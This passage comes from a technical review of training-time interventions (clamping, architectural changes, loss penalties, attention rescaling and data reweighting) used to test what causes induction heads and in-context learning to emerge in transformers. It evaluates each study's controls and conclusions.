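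The two results that do show slowing don't have this problem. They establish that each change to the data can slow a particular part even when the others are finished. To show that this accounts for the full delay in an ordinary run, one would also want to compare the sizes of the delays, because interaction between the parts could magnify a small slowdown in one of them.

Most of these results held when Singh and colleagues repeated the experiments with other initial weights, but in some of the ordinary runs the model learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. Singh and colleagues also suggest that language models with larger vocabularies might form induction heads later, because copying would be harder. This is reasonable, but the experiments don't test it. Changing a language model's vocabulary also changes how much text each token covers and how often tokens repeat.

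### How much the clamps establish

Fixing the match removed the phase change, and weakening the fixed match gradually brought it back, so in this model the sudden drop depends on matching being unfinished while copying develops. This is much closer to a causal explanation than observing that induction heads form at the same time as the drop. The main decomposition also held across the five sets of initial weights that Singh and colleagues tried.

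The evidence for the first layer as a separate part is less clear. Fixing previous-token attention alone hardly changed the loss curve, whereas fixing the whole first-layer computation made the drop in loss much sharper. One interpretation is that the slow step is copying the previous token rather than attending to it. But the second clamp also gives the second layer the characters and labels separately, when they would normally be added together, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task a bit easier.

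They argue that the easier task makes the remaining phase change more informative, because the later steps still interact with this help. They are right about the later steps, but this doesn't show how much of the sharper drop comes from having a finished first layer and how much from having the information already separated. A run that supplied clean labels for copying, while the first layer still had to learn, would help distinguish the two.

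Under a clamp, the parts also learn in conditions that never occur in the ordinary run. When the match is fixed, the copying step receives perfect attention from the first update, so every improvement in copying brings its full benefit. In the ordinary run, copying starts with weak and noisy attention, and its progress changes what the rest of the circuit learns. An exponential curve under a clamp therefore shows how a part can develop with complete support, but not how it developed in the ordinary run.

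Singh and colleagues are mostly careful in wording their causal claim. They write that the interaction of the three subcircuits "may" explain the phase change, though elsewhere they say they believe it primarily determines the change. The cautious wording seems right for all three subcircuits together. The evidence that matching and label copying delay each other is strong enough to drop the "may", at least in this model.

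### What clamping costs

Singh and colleagues estimate that clamping takes about three times as much compute per iteration as a progress measure, because training requires a backward pass to compute gradients as well as the forward pass that a progress measure needs. Some clamps also need an additional forward pass. But the clamped parts usually learn sooner, and a clamped run would use less compute overall if it needed fewer than a third as many iterations.

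This comparison makes clamping look somewhat better than it is, because a researcher doesn't have to compute a progress measure at every iteration. They might use a hundred checkpoints from a run with many thousands of updates. But if they must first train the original model to get those checkpoints, a short clamped run could still save time.

The character model is small enough that computing time hardly matters. An ordinary run of one million sequences took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, and the clamped runs took less. The experiment needed software that passes gradients correctly around the fixed activations, and in 2024 it wasn't clear that the common tools for studying saved models could do this.

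Clamping one circuit in a large language model doesn't give the model the vocabulary, grammar and other abilities that the circuit works with, and learning those could take most of the run. Researchers would also find it harder to specify what the clamped circuit should do. The character task always has one right label to attend to, but in ordinary text the current token may have no earlier occurrence, or several with different continuations. These problems may be bigger obstacles than the compute needed per iteration. Singh and colleagues present their small scale as a limitation and attribute it partly to their computing budget.

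### Later experiments that alter training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used clamps in a follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, to study an ability that appears and then fades. They trained a similar two-layer model on 12,800 classes of characters. This time each class kept the same label throughout training, and one of the two examples always belonged to the same class as the final character. The model could therefore either copy the label from the sequence or use the label it had learned during training.

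The model first learned to copy the label from the matching example, as an induction circuit does. Later it settled into a hybrid strategy, in which it had memorized which label goes with the final character but gave the right answer only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence.

When Singh and colleagues put the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, the model's behaviour hardly changed, except during the initial plateau. When they kept the first-layer weights from one checkpoint and took the other weights from later ones, the model behaved as it had at the earlier checkpoint. The switch between the two strategies, which share the second layer, must therefore happen mainly in the first layer, where heads stop attending to the previous token and attend to their own position instead.

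To find out whether this sharing helps the first strategy develop, the team had to intervene during training. They used data with random labels, on which only copying from the example works. A model trained from scratch on this data spent a long time on the plateau, but one with its second layer and output weights fixed at the values from the finished hybrid model learned quickly.

Those weights came from a run in which the model had earlier copied from examples, which might have left them suited to that strategy. So the team repeated the experiment with weights from a run whose data allowed only the hybrid strategy. The new model could still learn to copy from examples with weights taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into that run, but not with earlier or later ones.

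These clamps fix weights, even though the 2024 experiments had found a problem with doing so. The successful runs are still good evidence, because a poor fit between the layers would probably slow learning rather than speed it up. The failures are harder to interpret, because the later weights may have become too specialised for the hybrid strategy, as the team believes, or may have been a poor fit for a new first layer.

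The same paper directly compares a checkpoint test with a training-time intervention. In checkpoints from around the peak of the model's ability to copy from examples, removing first-layer Heads 1, 4 and 7 reduced that ability to chance. When the model was retrained from the same initial weights with those three heads switched off throughout, the ability still appeared, only slightly later, and faded somewhat more slowly. The heads were necessary for the ability in the trained model but not for its development, presumably because other heads took over their role.

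Another intervention tested whether the hybrid strategy depends on copying from examples, which comes before it in the ordinary run. The team prevented all the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token during training. Copying from examples never emerged, but the hybrid developed much as before, so it did not need the earlier strategy.

Other researchers have altered training in related ways. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) does roughly the opposite of supplying a finished part. It identifies the main directions in which the weights of a small transformer move while it learns an induction task. It then retrains the model from the same starting weights, removing those directions from every gradient:

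$$g' = g-UU^{\top}g$$

Here *g* is the original gradient and the columns of *U* are the directions to suppress. The method needs no prior knowledge of what each part of the circuit does, which is an advantage over clamping. But the runs stop at step 10,000, and the paper acknowledges that they don't show whether a suppressed model would eventually recover. The suppressed directions may therefore affect only how fast the model learns.

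In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) changed how long the plateau lasted by intervening on attention in small transformers. This is close to clamping the induction circuit's matching step, although it doesn't separate the rest of the circuit into parts.

Baherwani and colleagues intervened only on saved checkpoints in Pythia, and during training in small transformers. In Pythia, they took attention patterns from the first checkpoint at which the model gave the right answer and inserted them into the previous one. Inserting the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest individual effects recovered most of the jump in the right token's probability. They chose the heads and measured their combined effect on the same prompt, which may exaggerate the effect. This test also can't show how training would have continued. To study that, they trained small transformers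 on artificial tasks and pushed attention towards the correct pattern during training, and the plateau disappeared.

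## Changing the architecture, the objective or the attention pattern during training

To clamp a component, researchers have to know exactly what it should do once trained, and they rarely know this outside artificial tasks. A looser approach is to make a mechanism easier or harder to learn and let gradient descent determine what the network learns. Researchers have done this by changing the architecture, adding a term to the loss, or rescaling attention.

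### Induction in a single layer

Olsson and colleagues found neither induction heads nor a jump in in-context learning in their ordinary one-layer models. One would expect this if induction heads cause the jump, but they call it weak evidence because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. So they gave one-layer models a way to do induction and kept the rest of the architecture the same.

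In a standard transformer, an induction head relies on a previous-token head to put the preceding token into its keys. The "smeared key" architecture does this directly, by mixing each key with the key from the position before:

$$\tilde k_j^h=\sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

Here *j* is the position and *h* is the head. Training adjusts one number per head, $\alpha^h$, and the function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The queries and values are unchanged.

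In the earlier sequence "A B C A B ?", if σ(α) is close to 0, the key at C is nearly the key that the head computed for the B before it. A query for B at the final B then matches the position of C, where the value still carries C, so one head does what otherwise takes two. If σ(α) is close to 1, the head works like an ordinary attention head. The architecture therefore makes induction possible in one layer, but the head still has to learn to match and to copy.

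For each smeared-key model, the team trained an ordinary model of the same size in exactly the same way. The one-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change, while its ordinary counterpart didn't. With two layers, both models went through it, but the one with smeared keys did so earlier. (The main text says "two-layer and larger", but the technical details cover only one- and two-layer versions.)

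These results count against several other explanations. The paired models saw the same examples in the same order, so a particular stretch of data can't fully explain the timing. Olsson and colleagues had also worried that the phase change might occur when a model learns to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads just one of many new mechanisms. A one-layer model has no earlier heads to build on, so the jump doesn't require that general skill. They also reasoned that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time, but they report no such split.

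The experiment is less informative about what the heads do with the extra information. Smearing puts the previous token into the keys of every head, and a head could use it for something other than induction. Previous-token heads raised the same common-cause problem earlier. Smeared keys substitute for a previous-token head, so they would help anything that depends on one. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the large improvement, and they rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They trained each model only once, which leaves the size of the two-layer shift uncertain but matters little for the one-layer comparison, because the ordinary one-layer model can't form induction heads at all.

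### Attention between grammatically linked words

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* changed the objective instead. It used BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. The models had 12 layers and were trained on books and Wikipedia, with three random seeds for each version.

Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical links. In "Old dogs chase cats", "old" depends on "dogs" and "cats" depends on "chase". One head might connect adjectives to their nouns and another objects to their verbs. The paper calls this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

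To measure it, the team took each head *h* in layer *l* and used its attention weights α to guess the word that a given word depends on. The guess is the word with the largest weight in either direction:

$$f_{h,l}(x_i)=\arg\max_{x_j}\ \max\left(\alpha_{ij}^{(h,l)},\alpha_{ji}^{(h,l)}\right)$$

For each type of link, the score uses the head that predicted correctly most often. The score is the share of words for which these heads found the right partner, measured on 1,000 newspaper documents. BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of sentence pairs, provides a separate measure of grammatical ability. The model is right when it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence than to the ungrammatical one, so random guessing would score 50%.

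In ordinary training, the loss dropped steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps. During that drop, the attention score jumped and levelled off, and then grammatical accuracy began to rise sharply. Both changes remained abrupt when the team used continuous metrics. They were also abrupt when plotted against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps, so temporarily larger weight updates don't explain them.

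However, among 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. This is only weak evidence that the structure is useless, because all 25 had probably acquired it and differed only in degree, but it is a good reason to test the structure's effect by intervening.

The team did so by adding a regulariser, an extra term in the loss:

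$$L_{total}=L_{words}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\in P}\left(m_{ij}+m_{ji}\right)$$

$L_{words}$ is the usual loss on the hidden words, and *P* contains every pair of words in the text that an automatic parser marks as grammatically linked. $m_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight from word *i* to word *j* in any head of any layer. When λ is positive, attention between linked words raises the loss, so training suppresses that attention, while a negative λ makes training promote it.

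When Singh and colleagues switched off three particular heads throughout training, other heads seem to have taken over their role. Taking the maximum over all heads and layers guards against this, because a replacement head would incur the same penalty as soon as its attention weight became the largest.

| Syntactic attention | Steps | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
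| Promoted | 100,000 | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed | 100,000 | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 100,000 | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Promoted | 300,000 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed | 300,000 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 300,000 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The team fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, before testing it. The loss column excludes the regulariser.

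Suppression removed both breakthroughs and lowered the grammar score. The paper concludes that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, but the average score does not support so strong a conclusion, because the suppressed models still did better than chance. The paper also acknowledges that these models eventually develop other ways to represent some of the same abilities.

Suppression also made the models worse overall, but that does not obviously explain their poor grammar. In the table, the suppressed models at 300,000 steps had about the same loss and GLUE score as the ordinary models at 100,000 steps, but their grammar score was 0.62 instead of 0.74. Similarly, at 100,000 steps, the promoted models had a higher loss than the suppressed models but scored better on grammar. These are averages over three seeds, though, and the standard error of the 0.62 is 0.05.

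### Brief suppression and entangled factors

When syntactic attention was suppressed, the loss began to fall sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training, and the suppressed models were briefly ahead of the ordinary ones. The team infers that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, probably one that relies on more distant words. The suppressed models' predictions improved first with long stretches of text as context and only later with shorter ones.

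This suggested suppressing the structure only at the start. When the team removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. At 100,000 steps the test loss was 1.75, compared with 1.77 in ordinary training. By 300,000 steps the difference had gone, so the benefit was at most faster learning. The early gain may also be slightly exaggerated, because the team chose 3,000 steps as the best duration using that same test loss at 100,000 steps.

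Longer suppression harmed the models. They did worst when the penalty ended during the sharp fall at around 6,000 steps, and after much longer suppression the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred. The pattern was similar when each model was compared 50,000 steps after its penalty ended, so having less time to train without the penalty doesn't explain it. However, ending the penalty abruptly changes the objective, and a model may be especially sensitive to that in the middle of a phase change.

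The team raises a more basic worry, which applies to any intervention of this kind. A penalty aimed at one factor may also alter a related factor, and the related factor may cause the result. They respond that they targeted syntax as narrowly as they could, and that grammatical ability always rose after syntactic attention did, even when they changed the timing of the rise in attention. They accept that the important factor may be something closely associated with syntactic attention rather than the exact structure they measured.

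Attention to nearby words is an obvious possible confound, because grammatically linked words are often close together and the penalty therefore discourages both kinds of attention. The suppressed models did attend much less to nearby words. Shifting the onset of syntactic attention doesn't separate the two factors, because local attention could shift with it.

### From a progress measure to a test

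Gopalani and Hu studied a task that determines the right attention pattern. The model receives 16 numbers and must output the first one, then, for each neighbouring pair, the remainder when their sum is divided by 17. For an input that begins 3, 5, 16, the output begins 3, 8, 4. The main model is a transformer with one layer, one head and linear attention, which omits the usual step of turning attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

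During the plateau, the model gets the first output right and fails on the rest. It also tends to repeat itself, and within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its outputs are the same as the next one. The internal vectors at different output positions come to point in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu call this representation collapse.

Their attention progress measure is the share of all attention that goes to the positions the model needs:

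$$\text{APM}=\frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega}|A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)}|A_{ij}|}$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention from position *i* to position *j*, and Ω contains the pairs that matter, such as an output and either of the two numbers summed to produce it. The measure uses absolute values because linear attention can be negative. It rises gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly falls, the measure rises noticeably while repetition and collapse decline.

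Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was holding the model back or was improving because something else was improving. They multiplied the attention at the useful positions by a constant *c* for the rest of training.

A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, illustrates the size of this change. When the model predicts the ninth output, it can see 25 tokens, two of which matter. If it attends to all 25 equally, those two get 8% of its attention. Multiplying their scores by 10 raises that share to 47%, and multiplying them by 0.2 lowers it to under 2%.

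With *c* = 10 from the start, the model learned faster and repeated itself less, and cosine similarity peaked only briefly at about 0.6. Introducing the multiplier at step 25, 50 or 75 lowered similarity immediately. With *c* = 0.5 or 0.2, the model stayed on the plateau much longer, with more repetition and a longer collapse. It still learned the task eventually, since a network can offset a small multiplier by producing larger scores. Learning the attention pattern is therefore rate-setting here, but this test doesn't show whether it is necessary.

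In a second experiment, Gopalani and Hu tested whether any trained part of the model would have helped as much. They froze a trained model's embeddings (the vectors that represent each token and position) and its query and key weights, then retrained the rest from scratch. The plateau almost disappeared. When they instead froze the MLP layer or the embeddings at their trained values, the plateau remained. This partial control shows that supplying trained weights doesn't automatically speed up learning. It is weaker evidence that the MLP layer is easy to learn, because a new attention layer may fit a frozen MLP layer badly, as in Singh and colleagues' runs with frozen weights.

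These experiments also don't show that repetition or collapse prolongs the plateau. Changing attention altered repetition, collapse and the plateau together, so repetition and collapse may be side effects of poor attention. Another of the paper's tasks supports this interpretation, because when every correct output was a copy of the first input, the model quickly became repetitive but the loss had no noticeable plateau.

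Gopalani and Hu also found repetition and collapse early in the training of Pythia and OLMo-2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, average similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. They observed these models without intervening on them, so the causal result applies only to the small transformers.

### Controls for a general disturbance

The attention multiplier is the most precise of the three interventions, because the task specifies which positions matter and the main model has only one head. Smearing adds one number per head but changes the information available to every head. The grammar penalty acts on a pattern of behaviour across the network, so its intended effect is the hardest to separate from its side effects.

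The direction of the result also matters. Almost any disturbance can slow learning down, so when suppressing a mechanism delays an ability, the delay alone is weak evidence. Few disturbances make a model learn faster or give it a new ability. The results with smeared keys and with *c* = 10 are therefore hard to dismiss as general damage, but they could still come from help of a less specific kind than the researchers intended. In each case, a good control would keep the side effect and remove the intended one:

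| Intervention | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Smeared keys | Any use of the previous token helps | Mix the previous token into the queries instead |
| Grammar penalty | The model loses local attention, or the objective is simply harder | Penalise unlinked pairs of words that are equally far apart |
| Attention multiplier | A larger output from attention speeds up learning | Multiply all positions, or the same number of irrelevant ones |

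With smeared queries, where a head attends in a one-layer model could depend on the last two tokens, but still not on the token before the one it attends to, so induction would remain impossible. If in-context learning jumped anyway, induction heads would not be the explanation.

The control pairs for the grammar penalty should also start with similar attention weights, and the researchers should adjust λ until the two penalties raise the ordinary loss by about the same amount. If only the grammar penalty lowered the BLiMP score, neither local attention nor a harder objective would explain the result. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* does not report an experiment with a penalty on unlinked words.

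The multiplier needs a control because linear attention scores don't have to add up to 1. Multiplying the scores of the relevant positions by 10 therefore both enlarges the attention layer's output and gives those positions a larger share of it. Multiplying every score by 10 would change the size without changing the shares. Gopalani and Hu report neither this control nor one that multiplies the scores of irrelevant positions. Their runs with *c* below 1 don't separate the two effects, because a smaller output could by itself slow learning.

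None of these controls can distinguish a mechanism that an ability needs from one that only makes the ability appear earlier. Telling them apart requires longer training. In the BERT experiment, the gap in grammar performance between the ordinary and suppressed models grew from 0.07 at 100,000 steps to 0.13 at 300,000, so the suppressed models showed no sign of catching up. But the team had planned to train for a million steps and analysed only the first 300,000 because training became numerically unstable after that.

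## Changing the training data

Researchers can also change the examples a network learns from instead of the network itself. Singh and colleagues did this and found that extra characters slow down matching and extra labels slow down copying. Unlike clamping, this method is easy to apply to ordinary language models.

Changing the training data can affect a model's behaviour in more than one way. If repetitive text makes induction heads form earlier and the model also gets better at using long prompts, the heads may have caused the improvement, or the text may have caused it by training other parts of the model. An experiment on data can therefore give good evidence about what makes a circuit form but only weak evidence about what the circuit does.

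### Finding the examples that form an induction head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the training examples that contribute most to a particular attention head. They used influence functions, which estimate how a quantity would change if one example counted slightly more in training. Researchers usually apply these to a model's loss on a test example. Here the quantity is a score for how well one head does its job, and the calculation includes only that head's weights:

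$$I(z)=-\left(\nabla_{\theta_h} f\right)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_h}L(z)$$

*L*(*z*) is the loss on training example *z*, $\theta_h$ are the weights of head *h*, *f* is the head's score, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to $\theta_h$. *H* contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

In a hypothetical model with one weight, increasing the weight by one unit lowers the loss on *z* by 1 and raises the head's score by 3, and the curvature *H* is 2. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−1) = 1.5. Because this is positive, counting *z* more heavily in training should strengthen the head.

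For an induction head, *f* is how much the head adds to the logit of the token that copying would predict, measured on repeated random sequences. For a previous-token head, *f* is the head's average attention to the preceding token.

The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which isn't true during a phase change, and *H* has to be approximated. The scores are therefore best treated as a ranking that needs testing. Chen, Luo and Pan tested the ranking by retraining the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 to 160 million parameters.

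They scored every example from the part of training when the head forms. For the smallest model's induction head, they scored 1,024,000 examples and selected the top 100,000. In one experiment, they inserted extra copies of the selected examples at step 900, before the head's usual rise between steps 1,200 and 2,000. In another, they discarded the gradients from these examples so that the model learned nothing from them.

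Repeating the selected examples made both types of head form sooner, and removing them delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating or removing the same number of random examples had little effect. A stricter control for induction heads used examples that matched the selected ones in repeated token pairs and triples, entropy and subject area. The selected examples still had a larger effect, so the ranking reflects more than simple repetition.

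The examples in Chen, Luo and Pan's experiments are better described as setting how fast the heads develop. The team calls the examples necessary and sufficient for that development, but the altered runs eventually reached similar scores, and the induction score still rose noticeably when the team discarded the gradients from 95% of the examples in the window.

Many of the most influential examples are highly repetitive, including XML files, mathematical typesetting code, database records and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether this structure matters, the team gave 2,000 of the influential examples to a large language model, which extracted templates and wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding the generated text raised the induction score at the end of the window in all four models. The score rose from 0.432 to 0.485 in the smallest model and from 0.508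 to 0.558 in the largest.

The influential examples were spread evenly over the window. When the team replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential examples from earlier or later in training, the replacements also worked better than random ones. At least in Pythia, no particular batch seems to trigger the kind of phase change that Olsson and colleagues saw in their models. The pressure to form induction heads is present throughout, so the sudden rise must come from how the network responds to it.

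### How often and how reliably text repeats

*Predicting the Formation of Induction Heads* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes the useful kind of repetition more precisely. It reports a simple equation that uses batch size and context length to predict when induction heads will form. It also finds a boundary set by how often bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) repeat and how reliably a repeated first token is followed by the same second token.

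For instance, if a text contains "red car", "red car" and then "red bus", copying the word that last followed "red" correctly predicts the second "car" but also predicts "car" where the text has "bus". An induction head can improve more predictions when a text has more repetition, but some of its predictions will be wrong if the same word is not always followed by the same next word.

The equation is mainly useful for forecasting. Changing the batch size changes both the noise in each gradient and the number of tokens per update, and a longer context gives tokens more chances to recur, so a good fit doesn't show which of these matters. The evidence that the boundary is causal is stronger where the researchers generate artificial text and set the two properties themselves. In natural text, highly repetitive documents also differ from others in vocabulary, format and subject, and any of these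 might affect when the heads form.

### Working backwards from a circuit to its data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose a change to make inside the network and calculate which data should produce it. They first measure how each attention head responds to each token in the training text.

They sample many settings of the weights near those of a trained model, with low-loss settings coming up more often. For a head *C*, let $\phi_C$ be the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights vary. The susceptibility of the head to a token *y* in a context *x* is

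$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\operatorname{Cov}\left(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\right)$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token, *L* is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together across the samples. Up to a constant, the susceptibility is the rate at which the average of $\phi_C$ would change if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context.

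For small changes, these responses add up, which gives an equation that can be inverted:

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh,\qquad dh_{opt}=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{target}$$

- *h* lists the weights given to different pieces of data, and *dh* is a small change in them.
- μ lists the averages of the measured quantities, with one entry per head, and *dμ* is the resulting change.
- χ is the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each head and a column for each piece of data.
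- $d\mu_{target}$ is the change that the researchers want.
- $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which picks out the smallest change in the data that produces the target, if any change can.

Suppose there is one head and two kinds of text, with susceptibilities 3 and 4, and the target is an increase of 1. The formula raises the weights of the two kinds of text by 0.12 and 0.16, which meets the target because 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. The kind with the stronger effect on the head gets the larger increase.

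In the main experiment, Wang and Murfet used a singular value decomposition to split χ into pairs of patterns, each linking a set of heads to a set of tokens. The second pair links the induction circuit to tokens that complete a repeated bigram. If the target is that head pattern, the formula reduces to reweighting each token by how strongly it belongs to the matching token pattern.

The experiment used a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP layers. The team multiplied the loss on the tokens most closely tied to induction by zero, one, two or four, and gave weakly related tokens intermediate weights. They trained four models with different random seeds at each setting.

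| Weight on the strongest induction tokens | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed |
| 1 | Usual timing, typically one head and sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with higher scores |
| 4 | Formed earlier, with higher scores and often three heads |

The runs lasted about 20,000 steps, well beyond the point at which the circuit normally forms. This is good evidence that the reweighting prevents the circuit from forming on the usual timescale, though a much longer run might still produce one. Wang and Murfet don't report a control that reweights an equal number of random tokens. The results across four settings partly make up for this, because heads form earlier and in greater numbers as the weight rises, and a general disturbance is unlikely to cause that pattern.

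Besides affecting induction, removing the tokens changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. The runs with extra weight had a higher loss on the original data than the unaltered run, even though their induction heads formed sooner. Strengthening a useful circuit therefore doesn't guarantee a better model if the change in data also diverts the rest of the network from what it needs to learn.

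Calculating the weights took about 500 times as much compute as training the model, and the measurements came from a trained model that already had the circuit. Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities, which might make the method practical for larger networks.

A second experiment shows why a successful prediction may not confirm the reason behind it. Networks had to decide whether brackets were correctly nested, but the training data also allowed a simpler rule, which was to check whether there were as many opening brackets as closing ones. Wang and Murfet looked for sequences that would raise one solution's local learning coefficient more than the other's. Networks should then favour the solution with the lower coefficient.

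They trained 100 models on each version of the data and tested them on sequences where only the nesting rule gives the right answer. Average accuracy was 0.310 with the original data. It fell to 0.004 with the version meant to discourage nesting and rose to 0.497 with the version meant to discourage counting. This second version was supposed to work by raising the coefficient of the counting solution, but it worked by lowering both coefficients, with a larger fall for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for a formula based on very small changes.

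### Changes that come with the circuit

These experiments make a strong case that data can control when induction heads form. Chen, Luo and Pan go further and use their altered runs to argue that induction heads produce in-context learning. They measured in-context learning on Wikipedia text as the loss at the 500th token minus the average loss over the first 50. Repeating influential examples strengthened the induction heads and improved the score, while removing those examples had the opposite effects.

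The paper calls this direct causal evidence but accepts that hidden confounders remain possible. Changing the data did cause both effects, which is stronger evidence than seeing two curves rise together in an ordinary run. But the influence formula considers only one head's weights, whereas retraining updates every weight in the model. A file full of repeated tags could also train heads that recognise the format or track position in a list.

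The selected examples had roughly ten times as much estimated influence on induction heads as on most other heads, and repeating influential examples hardly changed the models' general loss or factual recall. General improvement is therefore an unlikely explanation for the change in the in-context score. Neither result shows how that score would have changed if the same data had been unable to strengthen the induction heads. The team did test the heads by ablation, but on an artificial copying task.

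A longer experiment has the same gap. In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used these influence scores to select the first 1.2 billion tokens of a 100-billion-token run. They trained two 1.485-billion-parameter models that differed only in the order of their training examples. One model was trained first on examples selected for both linking tokens to their predecessors and matching tokens, then on examples selected for matching alone. For the other model, these examples were placed elsewhere in the run.

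At the end of training, the model with the circuit-focused start had a perplexity of 12.503, compared with 12.558 for the other. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the difference is about 0.004 nats. This is small, but it appeared in all six types of text, and the model with the circuit-focused start had already reached the other's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens. There was one run per order, so we don't know how much the result would vary by chance. In three shorter comparisons with different initial weights, the circuit-focused start lowered perplexity by 1.0 to 1.6% after 3 billion tokens.

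Because both models saw the same examples, the benefit can't come from adding more repetitive text. The order of the early phase also seems to matter. In a separate test of a model with 160 million parameters, starting with the joint examples gave an overall perplexity of 7.669, compared with 7.687 when the two kinds were mixed and 7.702 when the order was reversed. But the ranking was the opposite on web text, and each order was again run only once.

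It is harder to tell whether the circuit accounts for the lasting benefit. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tracked a fixed set of heads and found that the circuit-focused start improved these heads' matching early in training, but not at the end. The most important heads changed during training, so the fixed set may have missed heads that took over the matching. The early circuit may instead have helped the model learn other things that lasted. The order itself may also have helped, because a model that sees the selected examples first sees slightly fewer of them later, when its training text becomes closer to the test text.

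### Training without a reward for copying

If in-context learning in general depends on induction heads, preventing a model from learning to copy should impair in-context learning broadly. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with HAPAX, a method named after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They left the text intact but ignored the loss at any token that completed a bigram already seen in the same context. If "red car" appeared twice, the model could read the second "car" but was not trained to predict it.

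The ordinary and HAPAX models each had 1 billion parameters and trained on 41.7 billion tokens, using the Pythia settings. HAPAX removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's.

Removing so many tokens could by itself have harmed learning, so the team also trained a model that ignored the same number of random positions. At step 5,000, that model continued repeated sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX. The choice of tokens therefore caused the loss of copying, at least over the first 5,000 steps.

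The team then tested 34 tasks that require something other than copying the text after a match. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model has to answer "Cairo". Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one may still appear among the examples. The team also ran a version that excluded the right answer from the examples.

| Prompt | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
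|---|---|---|
| The right answer may appear in the examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The right answer never appears in the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

In the second version, the ability also emerged at similar times in the two models. But the averages combine tasks with very different results. On three tasks about whole sentences, HAPAX scored 9.4% when the answer could appear in the prompt, and the ordinary model scored 39.2%. When the answer couldn't appear there, HAPAX scored 18.1% and the ordinary model 4.7%. Much of the ordinary model's success on these tasks seems to have come from reusing answers in the prompt.

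HAPAX may lead in the second row because it has learned to avoid copying, rather than because it is better at inferring tasks. Avoiding copying helps when the answer is never in the prompt. HAPAX's loss counts only positions where the correct token has never followed the preceding token in that context, so the training penalises copying as well as removing the reward for it. Its heads fit this explanation. Of the ten with the strongest matching patterns, six made the token to be copied less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

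HAPAX didn't eliminate induction heads completely. One of its 128 heads gradually reached a matching score above 80% over 1,800 steps, while 12 heads in the ordinary model did so suddenly. Some matching may come from the initial weights. Supplying previous-token information to an untrained model raised its highest matching score from 0.076 to 0.122. So the experiment shows that these abilities don't need the usual sudden emergence of induction heads, but a weak or partial induction mechanism might still have helped.

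The main comparison used one seed per condition, but two further seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored tokens similar to those that copying would predict, removed 52.5% of tokens from the loss. Among tasks with a clear difference, it did worse than the ordinary model on most when the answer could appear in the prompt, but better on 16 of 26 when it couldn't.

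### Copying and in-context learning

The results of the HAPAX and influence experiments seem to conflict over whether induction heads produce in-context learning because the experiments measure different abilities. Chen, Luo and Pan use a score based on how much loss falls over a long text. Şahin and colleagues found that Olsson and colleagues' version of this score, which compares loss at the 50th and 500th tokens, mostly reflects copying. The score improved suddenly in the ordinary model and worsened in the HAPAX model. When they kept only texts in which copying could predict neither token, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models no longer differed clearly.

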